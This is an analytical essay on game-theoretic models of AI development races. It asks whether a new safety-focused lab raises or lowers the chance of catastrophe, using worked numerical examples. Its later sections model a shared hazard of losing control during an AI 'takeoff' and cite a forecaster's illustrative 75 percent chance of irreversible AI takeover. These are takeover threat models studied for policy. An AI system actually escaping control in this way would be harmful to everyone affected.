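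| 1.5 | 0% (entrant wins) | 0% (entrant wins) |

At 1.2, the fully careful entrant makes the winner less safe. It scores 0.2, which would beat the old leader's 0.1, so the old leader cuts its safety from 0.8 to just under 0.7 and still wins. The old leader keeps responding this way until the entrant is 0.5 ahead, when winning would require it to be so unsafe that it prefers to lose. A perfectly careful lab can thus tighten a race if it is strong enough to threaten the leader but too weak to make it give up.

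An entrant with capability 0.7 does not affect how careful a leader with capability 0.8 is, as long as the entrant's enmity is at most 0.25, half that of its rivals. A lab that wanted only to prevent disaster would have an enmity of zero, because its payoff already includes the risk from a careless winner through s. It starts to make the race more dangerous when it also wants money or influence, or fears what a rival would do with a working system.

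The careful lab's rivals also have to believe this. If the leader takes the entrant for an ordinary competitor, it will prepare for one, and the careful lab will cause much of the tightening that a careless one would. In a one-shot model no lab can build a reputation, so that belief has to come from outside the model.

Teams can lower enmity by pledging to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a race in which every team promises to give part of any enormous profit to good causes, which shrinks the difference between winning and losing. If all the teams pledge half and regard the donations as 20 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity in the worked race falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. With the entrant at 0.7, the leader can then keep a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4. If only the entrant signs, the leader's level rises only to 0.45, so almost all of the benefit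 comes from the rivals signing.

### How a careful lab ends up as careless as the rest

Armstrong's teams differ in ability but want the same things. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) lets them want different things, and concludes that all players still put the same restrictions on their technology in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random.

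Each of N players chooses the strength, x, of its system, and fewer restrictions mean a higher x. Disaster follows if any system exceeds a critical strength that nobody knows, so the chance of disaster depends on the highest x chosen. If disaster doesn't happen, a player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players. A high α means that a small edge in strength usually wins. Disaster is worth −1 to everybody, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which can differ from player to player. A player with π = 0.1 would accept an extra 1 percent chance of disaster for an extra 10 percent chance of winning.

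Take two incumbents with π = 0.1, a careful entrant with a lower π, and α = 30. If the chance of disaster rises in proportion to strength, it is 39 percent in the safest equilibrium. Suppose the incumbents' systems are as strong as in that equilibrium and the entrant keeps its own 5 percent weaker. The chance of disaster is still 39 percent, because the incumbents' systems determine it, but the entrant wins less than 10 percent of the time, instead of a third of the time if it matched them. The entrant therefore loosens its restrictions until it catches up, since doing so gains it a great deal and adds no danger.

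It stops there because going further would raise the danger for everyone. Whether the common level holds depends on the most reckless player, the one with the highest π, who is always the first to be tempted to go higher. The entrant's greater fear of disaster no longer affects the calculation. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the disaster term cancels for every player. In Polborn's model, it cancels only for players below the top, because their own choices don't change it.

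If the entrant ends up with the same restrictions as the incumbents, its relative risk k is 1 and the risk gap is zero. Its chance of winning then brings no safety benefit, and the only effect of entry left to count is the harm from a faster race.

Polborn finds that a single developer would be safer than any group, that two competitors are the worst case, and that each further competitor makes the safest equilibrium slightly safer, provided nobody values victory more than survival. With more competitors, a small edge in strength is less likely to beat all the others, so each has less to gain from seeking one. In the example, adding a third competitor lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 39 percent.

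Polborn's model doesn't include timing either, but the simple race can supply it. If the two incumbents would face a 40 percent risk by finishing today and σT is 1, risk without the entrant is 20 percent. A third lab that has the same speed and behaves exactly as they do raises it to 24 percent. If the third lab's presence also cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion as in Polborn's example, risk is 22.6 percent, so dilution offsets about a third of the risk added by the faster race.

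### Which assumptions produce this

The most important assumption is that the least careful player sets the danger for everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which model firms racing over time, also assume that the technological frontier creates a disaster risk shared by all firms. Armstrong and colleagues assume instead that only the winner's system is dangerous, and their teams do not converge. In the worked race, the leader kept a safety level of 0.8 and the follower 0.4. If the danger from every lab's system added up, the labs would not converge either, because a careful lab that loosened its restrictions would always add to the total and so would stop sooner than a reckless one.

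The entrant must also value winning for its own sake. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime American bomb project, wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Polborn reads this as π = 0, and a player with π = 0 gains nothing by loosening its restrictions. (Compton later agreed to go on if the calculated odds of ending mankind were below about three in a million.) In this model the danger is the same whoever wins, so a lab that wants victory only to make the world safer also has π = 0 and no reason to be in the race.

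The result also assumes that loosening restrictions requires no investment. Polborn discusses a version in which strength does require investment. Players who value winning about equally still choose the same level of strength, but a player who values it considerably less may choose a lower level.

Finally, no player starts with a lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of two states a head start and lets each either race or pause. A state that races carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. In one of the four possible outcomes, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

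Suppose, for example, that losing safely is worth nothing, that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, and that the frontrunner would win 90 percent of the time if both paused. Under their formulas, with the lower setting for technological uncertainty, the frontrunner does best to pause even though the laggard races and its chance of winning rises from 10 to 33 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 5 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. So the two states need not behave alike, and it matters that the careful one is likely to finish first.

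But the leading state is careful because it is ahead, since both states have the same preferences. A careful lab that has just joined a race is usually behind. In the same example, a state that is behind would pause only if it thought a catastrophe was more than about 3.7 times as bad as a win is good.

Complete convergence therefore seems to result mainly from one strong assumption, that the least careful lab determines the outcome for everyone, though the other assumptions contribute. Weaker convergence appears in more models. Emery-Xu and colleagues model countries that differ in how much they fear a disaster, and find that a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. A careful entrant's k probably rises once it is in the race, even if it doesn't reach 1.

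### How surely a lead turns into victory

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the better performer is only more likely to win, and a parameter m, called *decisiveness*, sets how strongly performance affects the outcome. At m = 0 the winner is random. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1 and 88 percent at m = 10. As m approaches infinity, the model approaches Armstrong's.

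More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a team gains more by giving up safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments believed that the way to build a bomb was clear. Funding rose sharply, research became secret, and the Americans went on to carry out the first test even though Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. These events fit the claim, though a government fighting a world war had other reasons to hurry.

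Their model has two states and does not include an entrant committed to full safety, but its payoffs are enough to work out what such an entrant would do. In the case considered here, the entrant faces one equally capable incumbent, everything is public, and e is 0.9.

| Decisiveness m | Risk if entrant has incumbent's payoffs | Committed entrant's chance of winning | Risk if incumbent beats it | Overall risk with committed entrant |
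|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 28% | 19% | 14% |
| 10 | 78% | 14% | 18% | 16% |

A lone incumbent would have had no reason to cut safety, so at m = 5 and m = 10 both kinds of entrant make things worse. The committed entrant does far less damage, mostly because it is a much smaller threat to the incumbent. The winner-identity effect is zero at m = 2, where the incumbent is as careful as the entrant. It is 5.3 points at m = 5 and 2.5 points at m = 10, where the entrant rarely wins. The effect is largest in moderately decisive races, where the incumbent is careless but a careful lab still has some chance of winning.

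### What the teams know about each other

A team that learns it is far behind may give up, which eases the race, but one that learns it is close may abandon safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safest when teams knew no one's capability, not even their own, and Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm this. They also find that decisiveness, m, determines whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, knowing everyone's is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

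By this reasoning, an entrant should be open about its abilities early on, when research is uncertain and weak teams that are behind might otherwise gamble, and discreet near the end. That discretion would be a problem for a lab that wants outsiders to be able to check its work.

Bluffing is worse than either. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans, who privately believed they were far behind, built long-range missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 and the Soviets 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a state racing because it couldn't see how far ahead it was. But their model implies that a leader who discovers a wide gap should relax, and the Americans had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965. They also chose their other illustrations, such as the space race and South Africa's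 secret nuclear programme, to fit the theory, so these cases show that it could apply but don't test it.

A closer race isn't always more dangerous, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time and finds that, between bitter enemies, a capable laggard gambles while it is behind, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

### When the loser's system is dangerous too

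Labs test and release systems throughout a race, so even the loser may have run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. At γ = 1 only the winner's level matters, and at γ = 0.5 both matter equally.

The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct counts for more, whatever the teams know about each other. Each team then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If neither team knows anyone's capability and e is 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the equilibrium safety level by 0.55. Two rivals that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 choose 0.44 instead, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent. When each team knows its own capability, the danger also grows because the moderately strong teams,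 which often win, become the most reckless.

This also shrinks the winner-identity effect. Suppose the entrant's safety level is 1 and the incumbent's is 0.8. Overall safety is γ × 1 + (1 − γ) × 0.8 if the entrant wins and γ × 0.8 + (1 − γ) × 1 if the incumbent wins. The difference is (2γ − 1) × 0.2. A win by the entrant instead of the incumbent raises overall safety by 0.2 at γ = 1 and by 0.1 at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.5 it makes no difference, because the incumbent does as much damage from second place as from first.

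Even that may overstate the case for entry. Because the weights add up to one, a careful loser improves the average, as if its tests had replaced some of the winner's, but real labs' tests do not replace one another. If the incumbent's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and the entrant's has an independent 5 percent chance, building both carries a 24 percent chance of at least one disaster, whichever lab finishes first.

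## How an extra lab changes total speed and safety spending

One-shot models leave open whether a newcomer makes the incumbents hurry or discourages them. Economists worked on that question around 1980 while studying whether industries with many firms invent things sooner than industries with few.

### Two patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, describes identical firms competing for a single invention, where the first to make it collects the whole reward. Each firm pays for its research once, at the start, and a bigger payment buys a higher chance of success in every later year. When another firm joins, each of the others spends less, because the same money now buys a smaller chance of the prize. The invention still comes sooner, because the newcomer adds more research than the others cut.

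Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed firms' costs so that each pays a fixed sum to start and then a running cost every year until one wins. This change alone reverses Loury's first result, so each firm spends more when another joins.

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two identical labs compete for a prize of 72 (billions of dollars, say), with no interest or fixed costs. Doubling a lab's speed quadruples its costs. The costs give each lab a starting speed of 0.10, or roughly a 10 percent chance of finishing in any year, so the first lab to finish takes five years on average. Then a third identical lab joins.

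| | One payment at the start (Loury) | Yearly payments (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab's spending | 9 → 8 | 2.4 → 3.5 a year |
| Each lab's speed | 0.10 → 0.094 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| Average wait for the invention | 5 → 3.5 years | 5 → 2.8 years |

A lab that pays once, at the start, weighs a guaranteed cost against a chance of winning. In the two-lab race, it chooses the speed at which going a little faster would be worth exactly what it costs. If a second rival joins at the same speed, going a little faster is worth 11 percent less and costs the same, so the lab slows down.

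With yearly payments, a lab that finishes today wins the prize of 72 but gives up its place in the race. Against one rival, that place is worth 24, which is half the prize minus an average of 12 in running costs, so the net gain from finishing is 48. A second rival cuts the value of the place to 14.4 and raises the net gain to 57.6. The net gain and the lab's speed both rise by 20 percent. The lab spends faster but for a shorter time, and its average total bill falls from 12 to 9.6.

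AI labs pay in both ways. A data centre that must be finished before training begins is close to Loury's single payment, while salaries, electricity and rented chips are closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost. The mix affects the diversion share δ, the fraction of an entrant's speed that comes out of the incumbents'. In the example, δ is 0.12 with a single payment and −0.33 with yearly payments. In the central case of the simple race, a careful entrant can therefore have up to 0.56 of the incumbents' risk with a single payment, but only 0.33 with yearly payments. If five labs were already racing, the limits would be 0.68 and 0.44, so the test is easier to pass in a crowded field under either assumption.

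Loury also found that each firm invests more than is best for society. He worried about wasted research and counted an earlier invention as a benefit. If the invention might be catastrophic, his result that entry always hastens it becomes a reason for concern. But in both patent race models, spending only increases speed, and firms have no safety work to cut.

### Paying for speed and safety from one budget

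*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds each firm's choice of how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that its AGI ends in what the paper calls doom, but delays it.

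They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does. In Polborn's earlier model, where only restrictions mattered and firms had no budget limits, each competitor after the second had nearly the opposite effect. The models differ in several ways, but the newer one is closer to how AI labs work because safety and capability research use the same chips.

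The working paper's abstract states results without formulas. A simple model of a race, with invented numbers, produces the same pattern and shows one way it can arise. Every lab has the same resources and puts a share f of them into speed. Its chance of finishing in any month is proportional to f. If it wins, the chance of disaster is f/2, so a lab that spent everything on speed would cause a disaster in half of its wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a lab, losing safely is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to every lab, whoever causes it. The labs value later outcomes as much as earlier ones.

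A lab that wins can expect 1 − f, since it gains 1 if things go well and loses 1 if they don't. By finishing it also gives up its place in the race, worth U. So it chooses f to make f × (1 − f − U) as large as possible, which gives

f = (1 − U)/2

The less its place is worth, the harder the lab races, as in Lee and Wilde's model.

| Labs | Share put into speed | Chance of disaster | Value of a lab's place |
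|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 55% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 57% | 29% | −0.14 |

With two labs, each has a 40 percent chance of winning safely and a 20 percent chance of suffering a disaster, which makes its place worth 0.20. A third lab lowers each lab's chance of winning, so a place is worth less and every lab shifts toward speed. If the three labs share the resources that the two had, the race is 25 percent faster.

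### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size below which firms have a positive expected payoff from achieving AGI. Above that size, firms race even though the expected value is negative.

In the stripped-down race the critical size is three. With five labs, each has a 14 percent chance of winning safely and a 29 percent chance of suffering a disaster, so all five would be better off if nobody raced. But if one lab quits, the other four keep racing, and the lab that quit still faces a 27 percent chance of disaster with no chance of winning. Quitting is worth −0.27 and racing is worth −0.14, so the lab races. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She says that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so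 it might as well take part and hope to win.

The critical size depends on how bad the labs think a disaster would be. If they think it would be half as bad as a win is good, the critical size is four labs. If they think it would be ten times as bad, the critical size is barely above two, so three labs are already racing for something that each expects to be harmful. They still race in that case even though they are much more careful, with a 6 percent chance of disaster instead of 25.

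*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region", where firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a negative return. It proposes private liability as a remedy. The leading firm cannot tell in advance whether a failure of its system would be limited or existential, so if liability for limited failures deters it from deploying an uncertified system, the chance of an existential failure also falls.

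Bueno de Mesquita uses the result to explain why AI executives call for regulation while investing billions. A rule that binds every firm relieves them all of the pressure to trade safety for speed, so a firm can want it out of self-interest. A lab's calls for regulation are weak evidence that it is more careful than its rivals, because in this model its rivals would want the same rule.

In the working paper, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of doom when AGI arrives reverses at the critical size. According to the Harris account, extra resources may make the outcome safer in markets with few firms, because firms can spend more on safety as well as capability.

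Impatience produces this result in the simplified race. Suppose the labs discount the future at 10 percent a year, and a lab that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to finish. Quadrupling every lab's resources then lowers the chance of disaster from 23.2 to 21.6 percent with two labs, but raises it from 27.3 to 28.2 percent with five.

In the two-lab race, a lab's place has positive value, but waiting for the payoff reduces that value. More resources shorten the wait and make the place more valuable, so the lab has less reason to hurry. In the five-lab race, each lab expects a loss, so it benefits from delay. More resources bring the loss closer, which lowers the value of each lab's place further and leads the lab to put more into speed.

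These figures are chances of disaster once AGI has arrived, and they leave out what safety researchers elsewhere would have learned before then. This matters a lot for the two labs, which finish 3.7 times as fast with four times the resources. If outside research would have halved the risk over the original wait, as in the central case of the simple race, the overall chance of disaster rises from 11.6 to 17.0 percent, even though the risk on arrival is lower.

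Dziuda suggests policies that would limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The first part of that advice counts against founding another lab, unless the new lab's goals differ from those of the others.

### The cautious public project

The working paper models such a lab as a public project that enters the race and behaves cautiously. No other formal model comes as close to the question of the careful entrant, but the published claims about it are modest. The abstract lists cautious public entry among the policies that "can improve welfare in some environments". Welfare may include the benefits of AGI as well as the danger, so this claim is weaker than saying that the project lowers risk. The Harris account describes a government-sponsored project "designed to prioritize safety rather than speed", which would provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private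 competitors to be more cautious. Neither text gives the project's objective as a formula or identifies the environments in which it helps.

The simplified race model can show how much a new entrant's objective matters. Suppose a public project joins two private labs that are already racing. It has the same resources as either lab, and its objective could be any of four.

| What the project wants | Its share in speed | Private labs' share | Chance of disaster |
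|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, as much as a private lab does | 50% | 50% | 25.0% |
| The prize, half as much | 41% | 48% | 23.0% |
| Only to avoid disaster | 20% | 44% | 19.8% |
| Only to avoid disaster, and it fixes its share in advance | 10% | 42% | 19.3% |

Without the project the chance was 20 percent, so the project helps only if it has no interest in the prize. Even then it puts some resources into speed, because a win for the project is safer than a win for a private lab. If it chooses its share at the same time as the others, it puts 20 percent into speed to take wins from them. If it commits to 10 percent beforehand, it takes fewer wins but alarms the private labs less, and the result is a little better. It does harm if it puts more than 22 percent into speed.

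In every row, the two private labs put slightly more into speed than the 40 percent they did before the project came. This seems to contradict the Harris account, but the labs' response depends on what losing to the project is worth to them. If the project that fixes its share at 10 percent finishes first, a private lab gets no prize and faces a 5 percent chance of disaster, an outcome worth −0.05 to it. Its place in the two-lab race was worth 0.20. The project's arrival lowers the value of that place, so the lab speeds up.

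In a five-lab race, a place is worth −0.14 to a private lab, so losing to the careful project is an improvement. The private labs then slow down slightly, from 57.1 to 56.9 percent, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 28.6 to 27.7 percent. In this version, private labs respond with more caution when the field is already past the critical size, where they would rather lose to a careful project than keep racing. This may be one of the environments the abstract refers to.

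The two private labs are also more cautious when the third lab is the project than when it is another private lab. They put 42 percent into speed against the project, compared with 50 percent against a third private lab. Someone who expects a third competitor in any case can therefore fairly say that a careful one makes the others more cautious.

A public project may also be much easier to keep cautious than a private lab. A government can pay for it out of taxes, but a company has to find investors and customers, who want a share of the prize. In the table, an entrant that wants the prize half as much as its rivals raises the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points, even though it is more careful than they are.

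Competition may affect the release of AI systems differently from their development. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more alike. But firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, and then fewer enter than would maximise their joint profits. A careful lab willing to go first could provide some of that experience, but it might also worsen the race to release if its system closely resembled the incumbents'.

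### New resources and existing ones

So far the public project has brought its own resources. An entrant can also take resources already in the race, by hiring the incumbents' researchers or buying chips they would have bought. The next table compares these two cases when a third lab joins a two-lab race. "Existing resources" means that the three labs share equally what the two had before. The last column accounts for outside safety research, again assuming that it would have halved the risk over the original wait.

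| Who joins the two labs | Speed of the race | Chance of disaster on arrival | With outside safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary lab, new resources | 1.88 | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| Ordinary lab, existing resources | 1.25 | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Cautious project, new resources | 1.18 | 19.3% | 10.4% |
| Cautious project, existing resources | 0.78 | 19.3% | 8.5% |

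The cautious project here fixes its share of speed at 10 percent. With new resources, it lowers the risk on arrival by 0.7 points but makes the race 18 percent faster, and the lost safety research raises risk by slightly more than 0.7 points. It would lower overall risk only if less than about a quarter of the risk would have disappeared during the original wait. With existing resources, it slows the race, and risk falls by 1.5 points.

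An ordinary lab does harm even if it takes all its resources from the incumbents. Its diversion share is then only 0.4, whereas a share of 1 would mean the race was no faster. The share is below 1 because all three labs respond to the extra competition by moving resources from safety to speed. So evidence that a new lab hired mostly from its rivals would not be enough to show that the race ran at the same speed.

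When five labs are already racing, it matters less whether the cautious project uses new or existing resources. Counting outside safety research, the project lowers the risk from 14.3 percent to 14.0 percent with new resources and to 12.8 percent with existing ones. With new resources, it would lower the risk in this five-lab race however fast safety research progressed, because the private labs slow down enough to offset the danger the project adds.

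This suggests that careful people might do more good by changing a lab already in the race than by founding one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible commitment to slower, safer development, because its competitors should then slow down too. In the stripped-down race, if one of the two labs commits to putting 30 percent into speed instead of 40, the other drops to 36 percent. The chance of disaster on arrival falls from 20 to 16.6 percent, and the race is 18 percent slower. The value of the committed lab's place rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and the other lab's rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

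The promise has to bind the lab that makes it, because once the rival has slowed to 36 percent, the first lab would do better by going back up to 38. Outside inspectors could check that it doesn't, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that although verification slows the race during development, it can destabilize the final stage, when a lab may try to break away from the rest.

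## Models in which labs race over time under a shared hazard

In the models discussed so far, catastrophe could occur only when a lab built a decisive system. But a lab can also lose control of a weaker system before then, and a longer race gives this more time to happen. Several recent models therefore follow the race over time. In all of them, a disaster at one lab ruins every lab, so no lab can protect itself through its own caution alone. The models differ on what creates the danger, and therefore on whether a slower race is safer.

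### Holding a dangerous system and building the next one

Gan models labs during what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Progress accelerates because each lab's compute doubles every six months and because better models help with research. By the end, the same compute produces ten times as much progress as at the start. Returns to compute diminish, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. A lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. It takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the index and 3 months to cover the second.

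The danger has two sources. *State hazard* comes from keeping a model running, and it adds up month by month even if the lab trains nothing new. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it adds up with each gain in capability. Similarly, a mountaineer who camps on a ledge avoids the danger of climbing but is still exposed to the danger of high altitude.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers both kinds of hazard at every later level:

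hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the normal 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 percent of what it would have been. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, with state and step hazard contributing equally. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the index, which a lab at full speed crosses in those last three months. Safety researchers learn at a steady rate, so a month's pause reduces more of the danger near the start, when almost all of it is still ahead, than near the end. The system the lab holds during an early pause is also fairly safe, and far less dangerous than the one it would hold during a late pause.

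### When a slower race is more dangerous

The value of a month of delay can be positive or negative, because a lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability but also spends longer at each level.

In one extreme case, there is no step hazard and the state hazard is the same at every capability. Safety knowledge depends only on the calendar, so month ten is equally dangerous however fast the lab has moved. A lab that takes 19 months instead of 18 therefore faces one more month of hazard without making any earlier month safer. If the hazard would be 2 percent a month with no safety knowledge, then at Gan's rate of learning it falls to about 0.4 percent by month 18, and the extra month adds about that much to the total risk. An entrant that sped everybody up in such a race would lower the total risk, so the aggregate-speed effect would count in its favour.

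This depends on the assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Anyone who expects the danger to continue has less reason to hurry through takeoff.

In the main scenario, when three labs race at 50 percent, one more month removes about 10.8 percent of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 percent through longer exposure, a net reduction of 8.3 percent before rounding. If the takeoff took only 9 months at full speed and carried the same total risk, the extra knowledge would remove 11.0 percent, but the exposure would add 6.4 percent because the same danger would be packed into fewer months. The net reduction would be roughly half as large, so each month by which an entrant shortens the race does less damage in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. But a fast takeoff also gives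 labs less reason to hold back. If the rewards for being early stay the same, labs facing a 9-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

### Why a lab refuses a month that the industry would accept

Suppose three evenly matched labs compete for a commercial prize worth three times what each lab is worth without it. If each lab is worth 1 on its own, a one-third chance at a prize of 3 raises its expected worth to 2. Now one lab considers arriving a month later than planned.

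A month's delay lowers the lab's expected worth by 0.25 percent because money later is worth less than money now. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize. In Gan's calibration, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so the delay cuts that chance from 33.3 to 31.7 percent and expected worth by about another 2.5 percent. The total loss is about 2.75 percent. In return, the delay reduces the hazard, but the lab slows only its own research, and its systems carry a third of the industry's danger, so it gets only a third of the value of a month's delay by every lab. It therefore accepts the delay only if a delay by every lab would be worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

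For any number of labs N, racing labs settle where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here V is the value of a month, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize as a share of the labs' combined worth. With three labs, the right side is 0.75 percent for discounting, tripled because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, plus 7.5 percent for the contest.

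If a common rule slowed every lab at once, no lab would lose ground to another, and the industry would weigh the whole hazard against a discounting loss of 0.25 percent per month of delay. The labs would together accept any month of delay worth more than 0.25 percent, although none will delay alone for a month worth less than 8.3 percent. Under the common rule, the labs put only 0.06 percent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent.

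Gan derived the 8.3 percent by assuming that racing labs put half of their compute into research and setting κ to whatever value would make them do so. The figure therefore shows how strong the contest has to be if labs both race that hard and face that much danger, not how competitive they are. If the danger is much lower, labs may race without a contest. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and counting only their own share of the danger are enough to push research past 50 percent of their compute. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the labs hold similar views, a rival's arrival would explain little of their speed.

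### What a third lab adds

Adding a lab raises the threshold a month has to meet, from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, and each lab races harder. The left columns of the table give Gan's results. The right columns give results for the same scenario using a different way of counting that he also describes.

| Labs | Research share (industry danger at a given speed held constant) | Risk | Research share (each lab's danger held constant) | Risk |
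|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 35% | 87% |

In the left-hand version, two labs are together as dangerous as five labs moving at the same speed, because with N labs, each lab's systems carry 1/N of the industry's danger. Gan scales the danger this way to isolate how the number of labs changes their incentives, and he warns that it doesn't estimate the physical risk of adding a real lab. But a lab with one rival counts half of the danger it adds, while a lab with two rivals counts a third, so the two-lab race is more cautious partly because of the scaling. The comparison between 53 and 75 percent is therefore rough.

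In the right-hand version, each lab's danger at a given speed stays the same however many rivals it has. Two labs then race much harder, but a third still raises the risk by about 19 points. This can be checked against Gan's own results, where the risk is 57 percent when one of three racing labs cuts its research to almost nothing and the other two adjust. The weights don't change in that case because there are still three labs, and the risk is close to the 56 percent for two labs in the right-hand columns. So a third lab at full speed adds roughly 18 to 22 points in every version.

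But the versions differ in what causes the increase. With the industry's danger held constant, all of it comes from a faster race. With each lab's danger held constant, a third lab would raise the risk from 56 to 71 percent even if its rivals stayed at 35 percent research, because it adds a third dangerous system. All three labs speeding up then raises the risk to 75 percent. Two people who disagree about whether an entrant "speeds up the race" could both cite this model, one referring to the faster research and the other to the extra system.

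Which lab wins does not affect the risk in Gan's model, because the prize is only commercial and the losing labs still go through their own dangerous takeoff periods. If the third lab's systems could never cause a catastrophe but it raced at the same speed as the others, its rivals would still raise their research share from 35 to 50 percent, and by the same formulas the risk would rise from 56 to about 60 percent. Perfect safety therefore removes most of the harm of the lab's entry, but winning still does not let it reduce the risk.

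Even a slow newcomer raises the risk. If the third lab puts only 5 percent of its compute into research, its rivals put in 44 percent and the risk is 65 percent, 8 percentage points higher than when the third lab has almost stopped. The newcomer adds some danger itself and leads the others to speed up.

An entrant can lower the risk in this model only by changing what other labs do or know. If its example led all three labs to raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would be 54 percent, slightly less than if it had stayed out. If they raised it only to 10 percent, the risk would be 67.5 percent, more than if it had stayed out. Labs also race harder when safety research improves, which offsets part of the gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 66 percent, rather than to the 63 percent it would reach if labs went on as before.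 To offset the risk added by its own entry, the entrant would have to raise the productivity of every lab's safety research by more than 50 percent.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the number of labs would not affect their speed. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added, so any number of labs would choose the pace that a common rule would set. Gan calls this arrangement ideal open source and doubts that real releases come close, because labs publish late, keep some research to themselves and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

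### Where the numbers come from

Several of the inputs are judgements from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in August 2026. To illustrate a system of risk limits, the group imagined three leading companies and a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They thought the chance might fall to around 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China, if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. They gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Even the safer case allows an average risk of about 1 percent a month. They compare this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion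 chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Gan uses the 40 percent figure slightly differently, as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing. He calculates from it how fast safety knowledge accumulates. The learning rate of about 1.03 a year, which lowered the limit on the entrant's relative risk so much in the simple race, therefore rests on a forecaster's illustration of a different policy. If the pause left the risk at 60 percent instead, the same method would give a learning rate about a quarter lower.

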